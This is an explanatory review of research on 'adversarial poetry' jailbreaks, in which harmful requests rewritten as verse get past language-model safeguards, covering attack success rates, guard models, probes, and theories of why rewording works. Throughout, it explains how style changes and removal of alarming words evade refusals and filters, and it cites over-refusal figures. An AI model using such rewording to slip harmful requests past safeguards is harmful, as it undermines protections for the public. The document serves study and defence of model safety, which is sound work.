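# Can unusual style and structure hide harmful intent from language-model safeguards?

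## The claim and the safeguards it concerns

Large language models are programs that generate text one small piece at a time, and companies offer them as chatbots, writing aids and coding assistants. Developers train these models to decline requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon, and some add separate filters that check users' messages and the model's replies. A prompt that gets round these safeguards is called a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks only reword a request, which means changing its style (vocabulary, tone, imagery and genre) or structure (the order and layout of its parts, as in a list, a dialogue or a piece of code) while keeping what it asks for. For example, rewriting a blunt text message about how long to boil an egg as a formal letter changes its style, and laying it out as a numbered list changes its structure. Rewriting it as verse usually changes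 both.

In November 2025, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reported that 25 models from nine companies gave unsafe answers to 62% of the harmful requests that the team had written as poems. Most of the team belonged to Icaro Lab, a research group of the Italian AI-ethics company DexAI, or to Sapienza University of Rome. eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* (2025) relayed an explanation from DexAI's founder, Piercosma Bisconti, along with remarks he made to the Guardian. He said that poems have a structure that is not obvious, which makes harmful requests harder to predict and detect. The article added that language models write by estimating the most probable next word, so they rely on predictable context, which poetic language disrupts. *Poetry can trick AI chatbots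 into ignoring safety rules, new research shows* (Farrant, 2025), published by Euronews, went further and said that predicting the next word is what normally allows a model to filter harmful content.

Bisconti's co-authors were less sure. Federico Pierucci said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that the reason remained unclear. He compared a poem to an adversarial suffix, a string of text that researchers compute and append to a prompt to confuse a model. He suggested that both "surprise" the AI. Landymore, in *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, reported the next-word account as speculation and relayed Matteo Prandi's remark that the team should have spoken of riddles rather than poetry. That remark points to a different explanation, because a riddle hides its subject by indirection and can do so in ordinary, predictable sentences.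 Nautilus' *ChatGPT’s Biggest Foe* (2025) gave another explanation, that developers have tuned models to recognise "prose-shaped" danger.

The Nautilus version is the closest to the paper, in which Bisconti and colleagues suggested that safety filters rely on features "concentrated in prosaic surface forms" and do not track the underlying intent well enough. They acknowledged as a limitation that they had not identified the mechanism. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, May 2026), which Bisconti co-wrote, concluded that irregularities of style accumulate, change how a model processes the prompt, and avoid the trigger words that the model learned to react to in safety training. The lab's papers thus emphasize what models learned to treat as a sign of danger, while the press emphasized next-word prediction, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating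 these two hypotheses as one.

It matters, too, what the team counted. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that receive an answer judged unsafe:

ASR = (number of answers labelled unsafe) / (number of answers)

In Bisconti and colleagues' study, three language models acted as judges, and an answer counted as unsafe if at least two of them labelled it so. Unsafe answers included instructions, technical details and substantive advice, but also compliant engagement with a harmful request. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore measures how often the safeguards failed, but not how much the answers would have helped a criminal. It also cannot be used to identify which safeguard failed, because the team queried the models through their standard interfaces with the providers' default settings and said they had not assessed downstream filters. When eWeek wrote that verse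 makes it harder for "safety filters" to detect harmful intent, it extended the result to filters that the study had not tested separately.

### What it means to predict the next token

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. *SEALGuard* (2025), a paper on a safety filter for Southeast Asian languages, sets out the steps for a model with a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. The network first turns the text into a list of numbers at each position, the hidden state. A final layer then computes from the hidden state one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the scores become probabilities adding up to 1. The program takes the most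 probable token, appends it to the text and starts again. (Many chatbots draw a token at random according to the probabilities instead of always taking the top one.)

Surprisal measures how improbable a token was to the model, in bits. For a token with probability p it is −log₂ p, so that each halving of the probability adds one bit. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal of a text. Two invented texts of three tokens each show the arithmetic:

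| Token probabilities | Surprisals in bits | Average surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2² = 4 |
| 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 2⁴ = 16 |

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Each token of the second text is a quarter as probable as its counterpart in the first, so each surprisal is two bits higher and the perplexity is four times as high.

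The press explanation is incomplete. When a user sends a poem, the model already has the poem's words and predicts the answer. A very strange stanza that ends by asking for the capital of France leaves hardly any doubt about the next word. High surprisal in the request therefore does not by definition mean uncertainty about the reply, still less a reply that complies. The explanation needs the further premise that unusual wording lowers the probability of a refusal. This may well be true, but only experiments on particular models can support it.

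*DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts that are too hard to predict. It computes the probability of each token given the tokens before it and rejects the prompt if its perplexity is above a set limit. The operator chooses the limit by measuring a collection of safe prompts and finding the value that only a small share of them, such as 1%, would exceed. In that paper, the limit was 106. If verse has high perplexity, this kind of filter should catch more of it, which is the opposite of what the explanation implies.

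### Trained refusal, guard models and probes

At least three different safeguards can keep a chatbot from giving a harmful answer to a harmful request, though press accounts speak of "guardrails" or "safety mechanisms" as if there were only one.

Trained refusal is the answering model's own learned tendency to decline harmful requests. Sorokoletova and colleagues list the usual training methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer; and constitutional training, which works from written principles. All of them expose the model to prompts and responses, with some signal of which behaviour the developer wants. This training makes the opening words of a refusal the most probable continuation of many harmful requests. The model therefore produces refusals by next-token prediction,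 as it does all its answers, without a separate component.

A guard model is a separate language model that labels a request or an answer safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and widely used example built at Meta. The researchers had an in-house team label 13,997 prompts and responses, then trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of them. Llama Guard assesses the conversation but does not talk to the user. Each time it runs, it receives a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, an instruction to assess either the user or the chatbot, and the format for its verdict. Because the categories are part of the input, an operator can change the policy without retraining the model.

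Probes work from the inside. While a language model processes text it computes internal activations, long lists of numbers at each layer and each token, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the linear probes that they developed at Anthropic. The formula for the probability that an exchange is harmful, judged at a given token, is

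P(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b)

where ψ stands for the activations at that token, W for a list of weights and b for a constant, both learned from labelled exchanges. The function σ (the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since the answering model has computed ψ anyway, the probe costs next to nothing. One spurious token could still condemn a whole conversation, so the team averaged the scores over a sliding window of tokens during training.

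In the Anthropic design, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, where a probe and a separate classifier together produce the verdict. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two appear to pick up complementary signals, so combining them can work better than using either alone. Combining safeguards helps only if they fail on different inputs. A rewording that defeats a model's trained refusal may therefore fail against a probe or a guard model, or vice versa, so a result about one safeguard can't be assumed to hold for another.

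### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Many guard models are next-token predictors in the most literal way. In Llama Guard the words "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, the first line of the output must consist of one of them, and the operator can read a score off the probability of that first token. Let u be the model's score for "unsafe" and s its score for "safe". Comparing only these two labels gives

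P(unsafe) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

*ShieldGemma* (2024), by a team at Google, gives a slightly more general formula for a guard that answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text violates a policy. The formula has two adjustable constants, and it reduces to the one above with the values that the team used in its main comparison (a temperature of 1 and an uncertainty term of 0). *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of the variants of "Yes" and of "No" among the most probable tokens before comparing them, because a model may spread its probability over several spellings of the same label.

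Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by eᵘ shows that the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores: P(unsafe) = 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ᵘ⁻ˢ⁾). In an invented example, a guard model gives a harmful request in plain prose the scores u = 5 and s = 3, so the gap is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Someone then rewords the request and the scores become u = 3 and s = 4, so the gap is −1 and the probability drops to 0.27. If the operator blocks everything above a threshold of 0.5, the guard stops the original and lets the rewording through. The probability doesn't show why the scores changed. The rewording may have removed a telltale word, obscured the meaning, or made the request so vague that it really was less dangerous.

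Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch this rewording, but the guard would also block some harmless requests, because they score above 0.25 too. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. An ASR on its own can mislead for this reason, since a system that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ran their system on real traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor, so it wrongly flagged at most 0.05%.

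Some guards use something other than a next-token probability to reach a verdict. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents one version that writes its label and another that checks an answer while it is still streaming. The streaming version has two added classification heads, one to assess the user's prompt and one to assess each token of the answer as safe, unsafe or possibly controversial. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) likewise estimates, at every position of the answer, the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. It stops the stream after one token with a very high score or two consecutive tokens with somewhat lower scores.

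A guard that writes its label computes P(unsafe) in the same form as a linear probe. Its final layer computes u and s as weighted sums of the same hidden state, as the steps in *SEALGuard* show. The gap u − s is therefore also a weighted sum of that hidden state, and the formula for P(unsafe) passes it through the sigmoid. Which inputs a guard model can tell apart depends on what its network has put into the hidden state, and using a word as the label adds no particular weakness.

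### Two claims in one explanation

The popular explanation treats two separate claims as one. It says that a safeguard produces its verdict by next-token prediction and that the verdict depends on surface patterns, but the first claim does not imply the second.

Training on next-token prediction rewards whatever improves the prediction, and sometimes that is a grasp of content. For example, if a forty-page lease is followed by the words "Under clause 9 the tenant must therefore give notice of", the right next word depends on what the lease provides, and a model that only matched phrases would often get it wrong. *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (2023) credits GPT-4 with the ability in its title, based on the model's interpretations of eight short English poems that were unpublished when its training ended. A literary critic assessed the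 interpretations without knowing that an AI was involved. Eight poems and one critic are limited evidence, and interpreting a poem is a different task from refusing one, but the study suggests that a next-token predictor can sometimes understand figurative language. The Icaro Lab results also suggest this, because a model that supplies the instructions a poem asks for has evidently worked out what the poem asks for. The claim that harmful intent in verse is "harder to detect" therefore cannot just mean that it is harder to understand.

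The entailment fails in the other direction as well. A list of banned words predicts nothing at all, and no safeguard is more superficial.

Some guard models give their verdicts by predicting the next token and are also swayed by surface cues. A surface cue is a word, sentence pattern or format that often accompanies harmful requests but does not make them harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that many of the guard models it tested confidently predicted "safe" when the input was a single space, and many confidently predicted "unsafe" when the input was only the word "unsafe". The models were also more likely to label an empty response unsafe if the prompt before it was harmful. This is good evidence that cues alone can affect a verdict, but weaker evidence about real requests, where a guard model has a whole text to judge. The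 likely cause is an association learned from the training examples, which a classifier with a different output layer could have learned just as well.

Developers can also try to build a guard that weighs possible meanings before it outputs a label. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard that is instructed to compare the strongest safe and the strongest unsafe interpretation of a prompt. It has eight internal slots for each interpretation and sixteen more for deliberating between them, and then it writes "safe" or "unsafe". It takes experiments to determine whether the slots do what the instruction describes, but nothing in next-token prediction rules out the design.

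The two claims therefore need different tests. To test whether unpredictability weakens a safeguard, an experimenter has to vary a request's perplexity while keeping its meaning and telltale words constant. To test whether a safeguard relies on surface patterns, the experimenter has to vary the telltale words while keeping the intent constant, then vary the intent while keeping the words constant. A simple comparison of prose with verse changes all of these at once.

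### Three meanings of "shallow"

Critics of current safety training often call it shallow, and the word has at least three meanings.

A safeguard can be shallow in how it handles the request, relying on surface cues. Sorokoletova and colleagues have this in mind when they write about trigger words. Such a safeguard can be expected to pass harmful requests that lack the cues and refuse harmless ones that contain them.

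Safety training can also be shallow in the sense that it mainly changes the first few tokens of the model's answer. This is called shallow alignment. A refusal is usually clear from its opening words. If training has made those words probable but left the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was, an answer that begins to comply will tend to keep complying. A model could have this weakness even if it always recognised harm in prose, verse or code.

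The remaining sense concerns the model's internal representation. Recognising harm may be only weakly linked to refusing, so the activations might carry a clear signal that a poem asks for something dangerous even though the model answers it. A probe could then detect the signal and block the answer. If verse removes the signal, a probe on those activations would not work. Bisconti's phrase about requests that are harder to detect fits this second case better than the first, but an ASR does not distinguish between them because it records only the answer.

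## Theories of why rewording could hide harmful intent

Researchers and journalists have offered at least five explanations of how rewording could get a harmful request past a safeguard. Improbable text might disrupt the safeguard, or safety training might not extend to the style of the request. The safeguard might have been trained to respond to alarming words, which the rewording removes. It might fail to interpret the request. Or the literary form might suggest a harmless setting. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model, but each can be tested, and each calls for a different fix.

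### Unpredictability

The Icaro Lab researchers gave the fullest version of the press explanation in WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025). They compared poetry to "language at high temperature", in which words follow one another in improbable sequences. Temperature is a setting that controls how adventurously a program draws the next token. The program divides every token's score z by the temperature T before it applies the softmax:

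P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1 but only 0.73 at a temperature of 2. In this comparison, a poet habitually picks words that a language model would rarely produce at a low temperature.

A poem in the prompt does not change the chatbot's own temperature, however, so the analogy does not explain how an improbable request leads to a missed refusal. The most plausible explanation involves hidden states. A safeguard learns its weights from the hidden states that its training texts produce, and improbable text may produce hidden states unlike any of those, which would make the safeguard's scores unreliable. But unreliable scores should cause needless refusals of harmless poems as well as missed refusals of harmful ones. To explain a rise in harmful answers, the theory must also assume that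 the model answers by default and refuses only on a clear sign of danger. Bisconti and colleagues suggested that small models may have the opposite default and refuse when an input is ambiguous or atypical.

WIRED's reporter called the temperature comparison "a pretty way to say that Icaro Labs doesn't know". The researchers more or less conceded this, saying that adversarial poetry "shouldn't work" because it is still natural language, the change of style is modest and the harmful content remains visible. That is hard to reconcile with an explanation that relies on how strange the text is. They also described the model's internal representation to WIRED as a map in thousands of dimensions, with safety mechanisms as alarms in certain regions and verse taking a route that avoids them. This explanation doesn't require improbable text, since an ordinary sentence could also avoid the alarms,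 depending on where training has put them.

The unpredictability account can be tested using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model. If improbability causes safeguards to fail, failures should rise with perplexity even when the vocabulary stays the same. Evidence against the account would include refusal rates that held steady as perplexity rose, or highly predictable rewordings that bypassed safeguards as often as improbable ones. A correlation between the perplexity of poems and the attack success rate would be weak evidence for the account, because unexpected words often replace alarming ones.

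### Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the starting point for many later papers, proposed two ways in which safety training fails. One of these, mismatched generalisation, occurs when a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training does not cover. The model can then follow a harmful request but has not learned to refuse it. This gap arises because developers first train a model on a huge and varied body of text (pretraining) and then give it safety training on a much smaller and narrower set of examples. Both Bisconti and colleagues and Sorokoletova and colleagues place stylistic rewording in this category. On their view, pretraining has taught models to read verse, while safety training has taught them to refuse harmful requests written mostly in prose.

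The other category is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Wei and colleagues tested this idea with prompts that restricted the form of the answer so that an ordinary refusal would break the restrictions. As a control, they reversed the restrictions, and neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude v1.3 then gave a harmful answer to any of the 32 test requests. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

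A little algebra shows how the two categories differ. Wei and colleagues point out that the training objective of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based, rewards preferred answers but penalises drift from the original model. If these were its only two terms, the best solution would have a simple form:

odds of refusing after training = odds of refusing before training × e^Δ

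Here Δ is the extra reward for refusing, divided by the strength of the penalty on drift. Suppose that the original model would refuse a plain harmful request 10% of the time and that training has produced a Δ of 5. The odds rise from 1/9 to about 16.5, which is a 94% chance of refusing. The invented figures below change one quantity at a time:

| Request | Chance of refusing before training | Δ | Chance of refusing after training |
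|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 10% | 5 | 94% |
| Competing objectives: the prompt makes a refusal an unlikely continuation | 0.1% | 5 | 13% |
| Mismatched generalisation: training has had little effect on this style | 10% | 1 | 23% |

In the second row, the model has learned to refuse as firmly as ever, but the prompt counteracts that training. In the third row, nothing counteracts the training, but it has not generalized to the prompt. The formula also shows that this kind of training can make a harmful answer rare but never impossible, because no finite Δ reduces its probability to zero. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call such training support-preserving because every answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards.

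If competing objectives explain the poetry result, a poem that makes no demands on the form of the answer should lose much of its advantage. Bisconti and colleagues' handwritten poems each ended in an explicit instruction, so their headline figure cannot rule out this explanation.

Another problem with mismatched generalisation is that it can explain any failure after the fact, because one can always say that safety training did not cover the rewording that worked. Testing the theory requires an independent measure of coverage, such as the number of safety examples in each style. If the theory is right, failures should cluster in the styles with few examples, and adding refusals in one of those styles should fix the failures there. Developers seldom publish their safety data, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses about proprietary models only indirectly.

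One of their observations does fit the prediction. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and the model refused every role-play prompt the team tried. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other method produced a harmful answer, so the training had protected against one format and left others open. Claude v1.3 also refused a harmless control request in the role-play format. It seems to have learned to avoid the format as well as the harm, which is hard to explain by missing coverage alone.

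Wei and colleagues tested models from 2023, and the particular weaknesses they found are out of date. Their two categories are still used, although *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. In a later restatement, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety training is prone to overfitting to the patterns in its training data. Overfitting would explain why a safeguard fails, while Wei's definition of mismatched generalisation only identifies where it will fail.

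### Shortcut learning

A model learns a shortcut when its training leads it to rely on a surface cue. Suppose that a developer trains a safeguard on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, and that one alarming word is distributed like this:

| | Word present | Word absent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 475 | 25 |
| Harmless requests | 25 | 475 |

The rule "refuse if the word occurs" correctly classifies 475 harmful and 475 harmless requests, so it is 95% accurate. A rule that tracked intent would do better, but only 50 of the 1,000 examples distinguish the two rules, and the word is far easier to detect than the intent. Training therefore rewards the shortcut almost as much as it rewards tracking intent. Testing may not expose the shortcut, because a fresh sample with the same proportions would again show about 95% accuracy.

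Now suppose someone rewords the 500 harmful requests so that only 50 still contain the word. The rule catches those 50 (10%) and misses the other 450, although the requests are as harmful as before. It also still refuses every harmless question that contains the word. In the original sample this affected only 25 people out of 500, but in a test made up only of such questions, the rule would refuse all of them.

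WIRED described one type of guardrail as a classifier that checks prompts for key words and phrases, which is close to this rule. Trained refusal and guard models weigh many features at once and may well take intent into account, but they can still fail in the same way. In the toy data, the word is 19 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones (95% against 5%). A safeguard that has learned these frequencies, and treats the word as independent of its other evidence, multiplies the odds of harm by 19 when the word is present and divides them by 19 when it is absent. If the rest of the request gives odds of 10 to 1 that the user means harm, the odds with the word are 190 to 1, and the safeguard refuses. Without the word, they are 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%, and the safeguard lets the request through because it gives the missing word too much weight against the other evidence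 of intent.

The cue can also be a sentence pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call the link between a sentence pattern and a subject area spurious when the pattern is significantly more frequent within that subject than in the data as a whole. The alarming word in the toy case is a spurious cue by the same definition, since it appears in 95% of harmful requests and 50% of all requests. In their experiments, language models learned to associate sentence patterns with subjects, which shows that models can pick up cues of this kind. Federico Pierucci of Icaro Lab seems to have meant something similar when he told DW that a text can be rewritten in infinitely many ways and that not every version "will be as alarming as the original".

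Shortcut learning predicts that a model will answer harmful requests that lack alarming words, even in fluent, ordinary prose, and refuse harmless requests that contain them (over-refusal). The same rule produces both errors. The unpredictability account does not predict the first error, since fluent prose has low perplexity, and neither does a pure coverage gap, since safety training covers ordinary prose best. A model that missed many reworded harmful requests but rarely refused harmless questions with alarming words would be poor evidence for this shortcut, though it might be relying on some other cue.

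### Failure of comprehension

A safeguard may miss the harm in a poem because it does not understand the poem. Bisconti and colleagues raised a form of this idea to explain why smaller models often refused more than larger ones from the same company. They hypothesized that a small model may be unable to interpret the metaphors and so never find the harmful request, but said this needs further checking. In the GPT-5 family, the smallest and largest models differed by two poems out of twenty, though the order was the same for the 1,200 requests that a program had converted into verse.

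On this hypothesis, failing to understand a request keeps a model safe. If poor comprehension instead explained the successful jailbreaks, the answers should be useless to the person asking, because a model cannot supply what it has not understood. The model might comment on the imagery, or give baking advice to someone who used an oven as a metaphor. Competent harmful answers would refute poor comprehension as an explanation for why trained refusal fails. The Icaro Lab researchers do not believe this explanation for large models either, since they told WIRED that the models' interpretive capacity is very high.

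Wei and colleagues put requests into a common text encoding and sorted the replies into refusals, on-topic harmful answers and unclear replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller OpenAI model in the study, mostly failed to understand the requests, giving unclear replies to 91% and harmful answers to 3%. GPT-4 gave no unclear replies but answered 34% harmfully. Its greater ability made it easier to misuse in this respect. These results may not apply to poems, because a model's misreading of a metaphor can go unnoticed, whereas a failure to decode text is usually obvious.

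The attack success rate is a poor test of whether a model understood the request, because it does not measure how useful the answers are. Wei and colleagues did not score the quality of the answers either, although they remarked that many appeared informative and accurate. A test of comprehension needs a separate score for whether the answer would help. It must also allow for delay, because a model might begin to comply and work out the poem's meaning only as it writes. If so, asking the model to restate the request in plain words before it answers should bring the refusals back.

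A guard model may misread a harmful poem that the answering model understands, and the user then receives a competent harmful answer. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode a message cannot flag it. If guards fail because they misread poems, those that miss a harmful poem should also be bad at paraphrasing it, and more capable guards should miss fewer.

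*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no external filter running significantly faster than the model can catch every disguised harmful request. This worst-case result shows that such models and requests exist, but Ball and colleagues concede that the model they constructed may behave in a contrived way. The disguise in their proof depends on a computation that the filter has no time to complete. Most poems need no long calculation to interpret, and a fairly small guard model may be able to interpret them. The theorem therefore does not establish how often a real filter misses an ordinary rewording, or whether better training would help. It also concerns filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not directly limit probes, which use those internals.

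Dutt and colleagues tried to close the gap between theory and practice by putting simple filters around existing models. The rate of harmful output fell as they gave the filters more attempts, then levelled off above zero. But they used keywords to decide which outputs were harmful, which can flag harmless answers and miss harmful ones, so the remaining rate is a poor measure of how many harmful answers got through.

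### Benign association

Bisconti and colleagues mention in passing that poetic style has "strong associations with benign, non-threatening contexts". Most people who ask a chatbot about verse are doing homework or writing birthday cards, and few want to make a weapon. A model trained on such material could learn to treat verse as a sign that a request is harmless. Verse would then add evidence of harmlessness, rather than remove evidence of harm as rewording does in the shortcut account above.

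Suppose a request contains the alarming word, which gives odds of harm of 19 to 1 if harmful and harmless requests are equally common. Suppose also that verse is 20 times as common among harmless requests as among harmful ones. If the request is in verse, the toy safeguard divides the odds by 20, which gives 0.95 to 1. The probability of harm is then just under one half, so the safeguard lets the request through even though it still contains the alarming word.

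One could regard this as a special case of shortcut learning, in which the safeguard relies on a cue for safety rather than a cue for danger. It is less obviously a mistake, though, because taking the form into account is reasonable if poems are seldom malicious. It becomes a problem when people with bad intentions find out that the safeguard does this. Bisconti and colleagues describe a related effect in role-play prompts, where a fictional frame makes it unclear whether the refusal policy still applies. A request openly framed as fiction also gives the model an instruction to follow, so benign association can be hard to distinguish from competing objectives.

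The best test would compare forms that are about equally unusual ways to ask a question but have different associations, such as a lullaby and a ransom note. If the two were matched for perplexity, vocabulary and clarity, the unpredictability account would predict similar failure rates, whereas the benign-association account would predict fewer refusals only for the lullaby. Harmless questions with alarming words would provide another test. A safeguard that relies only on those words should refuse the questions as often in verse as in prose, but one that treats verse as a sign of harmless intent should refuse them less often in verse.

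### The predictions side by side

Almost all of these theories are consistent with verse getting more harmful answers than prose, so that finding alone does little to distinguish between them. The predictions in the table are for experiments that hold some features of the request constant or measure more than the number of harmful answers.

| Account | Proposed mechanism | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
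|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Improbable text makes the safeguard's scores unreliable | Failures rise with perplexity even when vocabulary is fixed | Failure rates stay flat as perplexity rises |
| Mismatched generalisation | Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle | Failures cluster in styles with few safety examples, and adding examples repairs those styles | Failures are just as common in well-covered styles |
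| Shortcut learning | Training rewards reliance on surface cues | Fluent harmful requests without alarming words get through, and harmless ones with them meet refusals | Removing or adding the words makes no difference while intent stays the same |
| Failure of comprehension | The safeguard does not grasp the request | In trained refusal, answers are useless; in a separate guard, the guard also fails to paraphrase what it misses | Models give competent harmful answers; guards paraphrase correctly the requests they miss |
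| Benign association | A literary form signals a harmless setting | Refusals fall in harmless-seeming forms even when alarming words remain | Equally unusual but menacing forms reduce refusals just as much |

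## Comparisons of the same request in different styles

A paired comparison is the simplest way to find out whether style matters. An experimenter writes one harmful request in two styles, sends both versions to the same model, and takes any difference in the answers as the effect of style. Over many requests, the effect is the difference between two attack success rates:

effect of style = ASR(reworded) − ASR(original)

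Comparing each request with a reworded version of itself keeps the subject and seriousness of the requests the same in both groups, which comparing unrelated poems and prose would not do. The comparison supports a conclusion about style only if the rewording changed nothing else.

The effect is also a net figure. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 440 of 1,200 requests only when they are written in verse, and to another 20 only when they are written in prose. The effect is (440 − 20)/1,200, or 35 percentage points, the same as if the counts were 420 and 0. Some of these differences would appear even without rewording, because a chatbot that samples its tokens at random may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

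### The poetry study

Bisconti and colleagues took their 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The requests cover 12 kinds of harm equally, and half suggest a skilled user and half an unskilled one. The team had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 turn each request into a poem, using five of their own poems as style examples. They discarded the poems that had strayed from the original kind of harm (fewer than 1%). They gave each original request and remaining poem once to each of the 25 models, collecting about 60,000 answers.

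The latest version of the paper, dated 16 January 2026, gives these rates:

| Provider | ASR in prose | ASR in verse | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% | +62.1 |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% | +56.9 |
| Qwen | 6.32% | 62.20% | +55.9 |
| Mistral AI | 21.89% | 70.65% | +48.8 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.05% | 52.20% | +46.2 |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% | +38.2 |
| xAI | 11.88% | 34.99% | +23.1 |
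| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% | +7.0 |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% | +3.1 |
| All 25 models | 8.08% | 43.07% | +35.0 |

The rate rose for all 12 kinds of harm. For requests that invade someone's privacy, it rose from 8.07% to 52.78%. Sexual content had the smallest rise, from 11.90% to 36.54%.

The 62% in the headlines comes from a separate set of 20 poems, which the team wrote by hand in English and Italian on requests they chose themselves. The paper's tables give no prose rate for these requests. With 20 poems, one answer changes a model's rate by five percentage points. One caption also calls them the "top 20", so the team may have picked them from a larger set. The 43% is the better estimate of the effect of verse on an ordinary set of harmful requests.

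All these figures describe models that were on offer in 2025, and the companies have since released newer ones.

### How universal the effect was

The paper's title calls poetry a "universal" jailbreak. The lab explained in a later paper that it calls an attack universal if it has non-trivial success in every model family without being adapted to each model. The rate of unsafe answers rose for every provider, so the claim depends on what counts as non-trivial. Seven of the 25 models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 10% of the poems. The rate for GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, rose from 0.82% to 1.47%, or from roughly 10 answers to 18, which could be chance. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 2.27% to 0.60%, or from about 27 answers to about 7, which is unlikely to be chance. Bisconti and colleagues nevertheless describe a "uniform degradation in safety performance".

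Comparing odds is fairer than comparing percentage points, which can make an effect look small when a model's starting rate of unsafe answers is near zero. Verse multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by about 23 for DeepSeek's models, 5 for OpenAI's and 2.6 for Anthropic's. The team found that a model's provider predicted its vulnerability better than its size did. The press explanation can't account for such large differences, because all 25 models write by predicting the next token. The differences more likely come from how each company trained its models or what filters it put around them.

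### Smaller models

The paper also reports that smaller models "consistently" refuse more often than larger ones from the same provider. The GPT-5 family fits this pattern, with attack success rates on the 1,200 poems of 1.47%, 3.73% and 6.14% from smallest to largest. Google's three Gemini 2.5 models follow the same order, but their rates are within two percentage points of each other.

The tables give less support to the claim for other model families, including Claude and Grok, which the text cites as further examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 did have the lowest rate of Anthropic's three models, but the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 had a higher rate than the larger Opus 4.1 (9.69% against 5.45%). Grok 4 Fast, the lighter version of Grok 4, did slightly worse than Grok 4. The order is clearly reversed for gpt-oss, OpenAI's pair of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The smaller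 one gave unsafe answers to 23.26% of the poems and the larger one to 8.94%.

The paper did not test either of its explanations, poor comprehension and caution with unusual input, and its labels do not distinguish between them. "Safe" covers both refusals and harmless remarks about the poem. One of the paper's own examples of a safe response merely observes that the poem describes a process metaphorically. Counting refusals and remarks separately would be an easy next step, because a model that did not understand the poems should produce many such remarks, while a cautious model should refuse.

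### What else changed

Turning a request into verse replaced much of its vocabulary, changed its length and added imagery, often with a little story. Bisconti and colleagues did not isolate which of these changes weakened the refusals. Later experiments try to find out by removing one poetic device at a time.

The rewriting may also have changed the request itself. According to the paper, DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to render the request faithfully and not to enrich the harmful content. But the instruction that Sorokoletova and colleagues printed, for what appears to be the same set of poems, also required the poem to disguise the request. On their version of the test, Qwen3-14B, which was not among the original 25 models, gave unsafe answers to 125 of 1,197 prose requests (10%) and 563 of 1,200 poems (47%). That is close to the earlier result, but it measures the effects of verse and concealment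 together.

The study would have been more informative with a third version of each request, in prose as odd as the poems. If that prose worked as well as verse, metre and line breaks would have little to do with the effect. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), which discusses the study and comes from outside the lab, calls the exclusion of experimental prose "a serious limitation".

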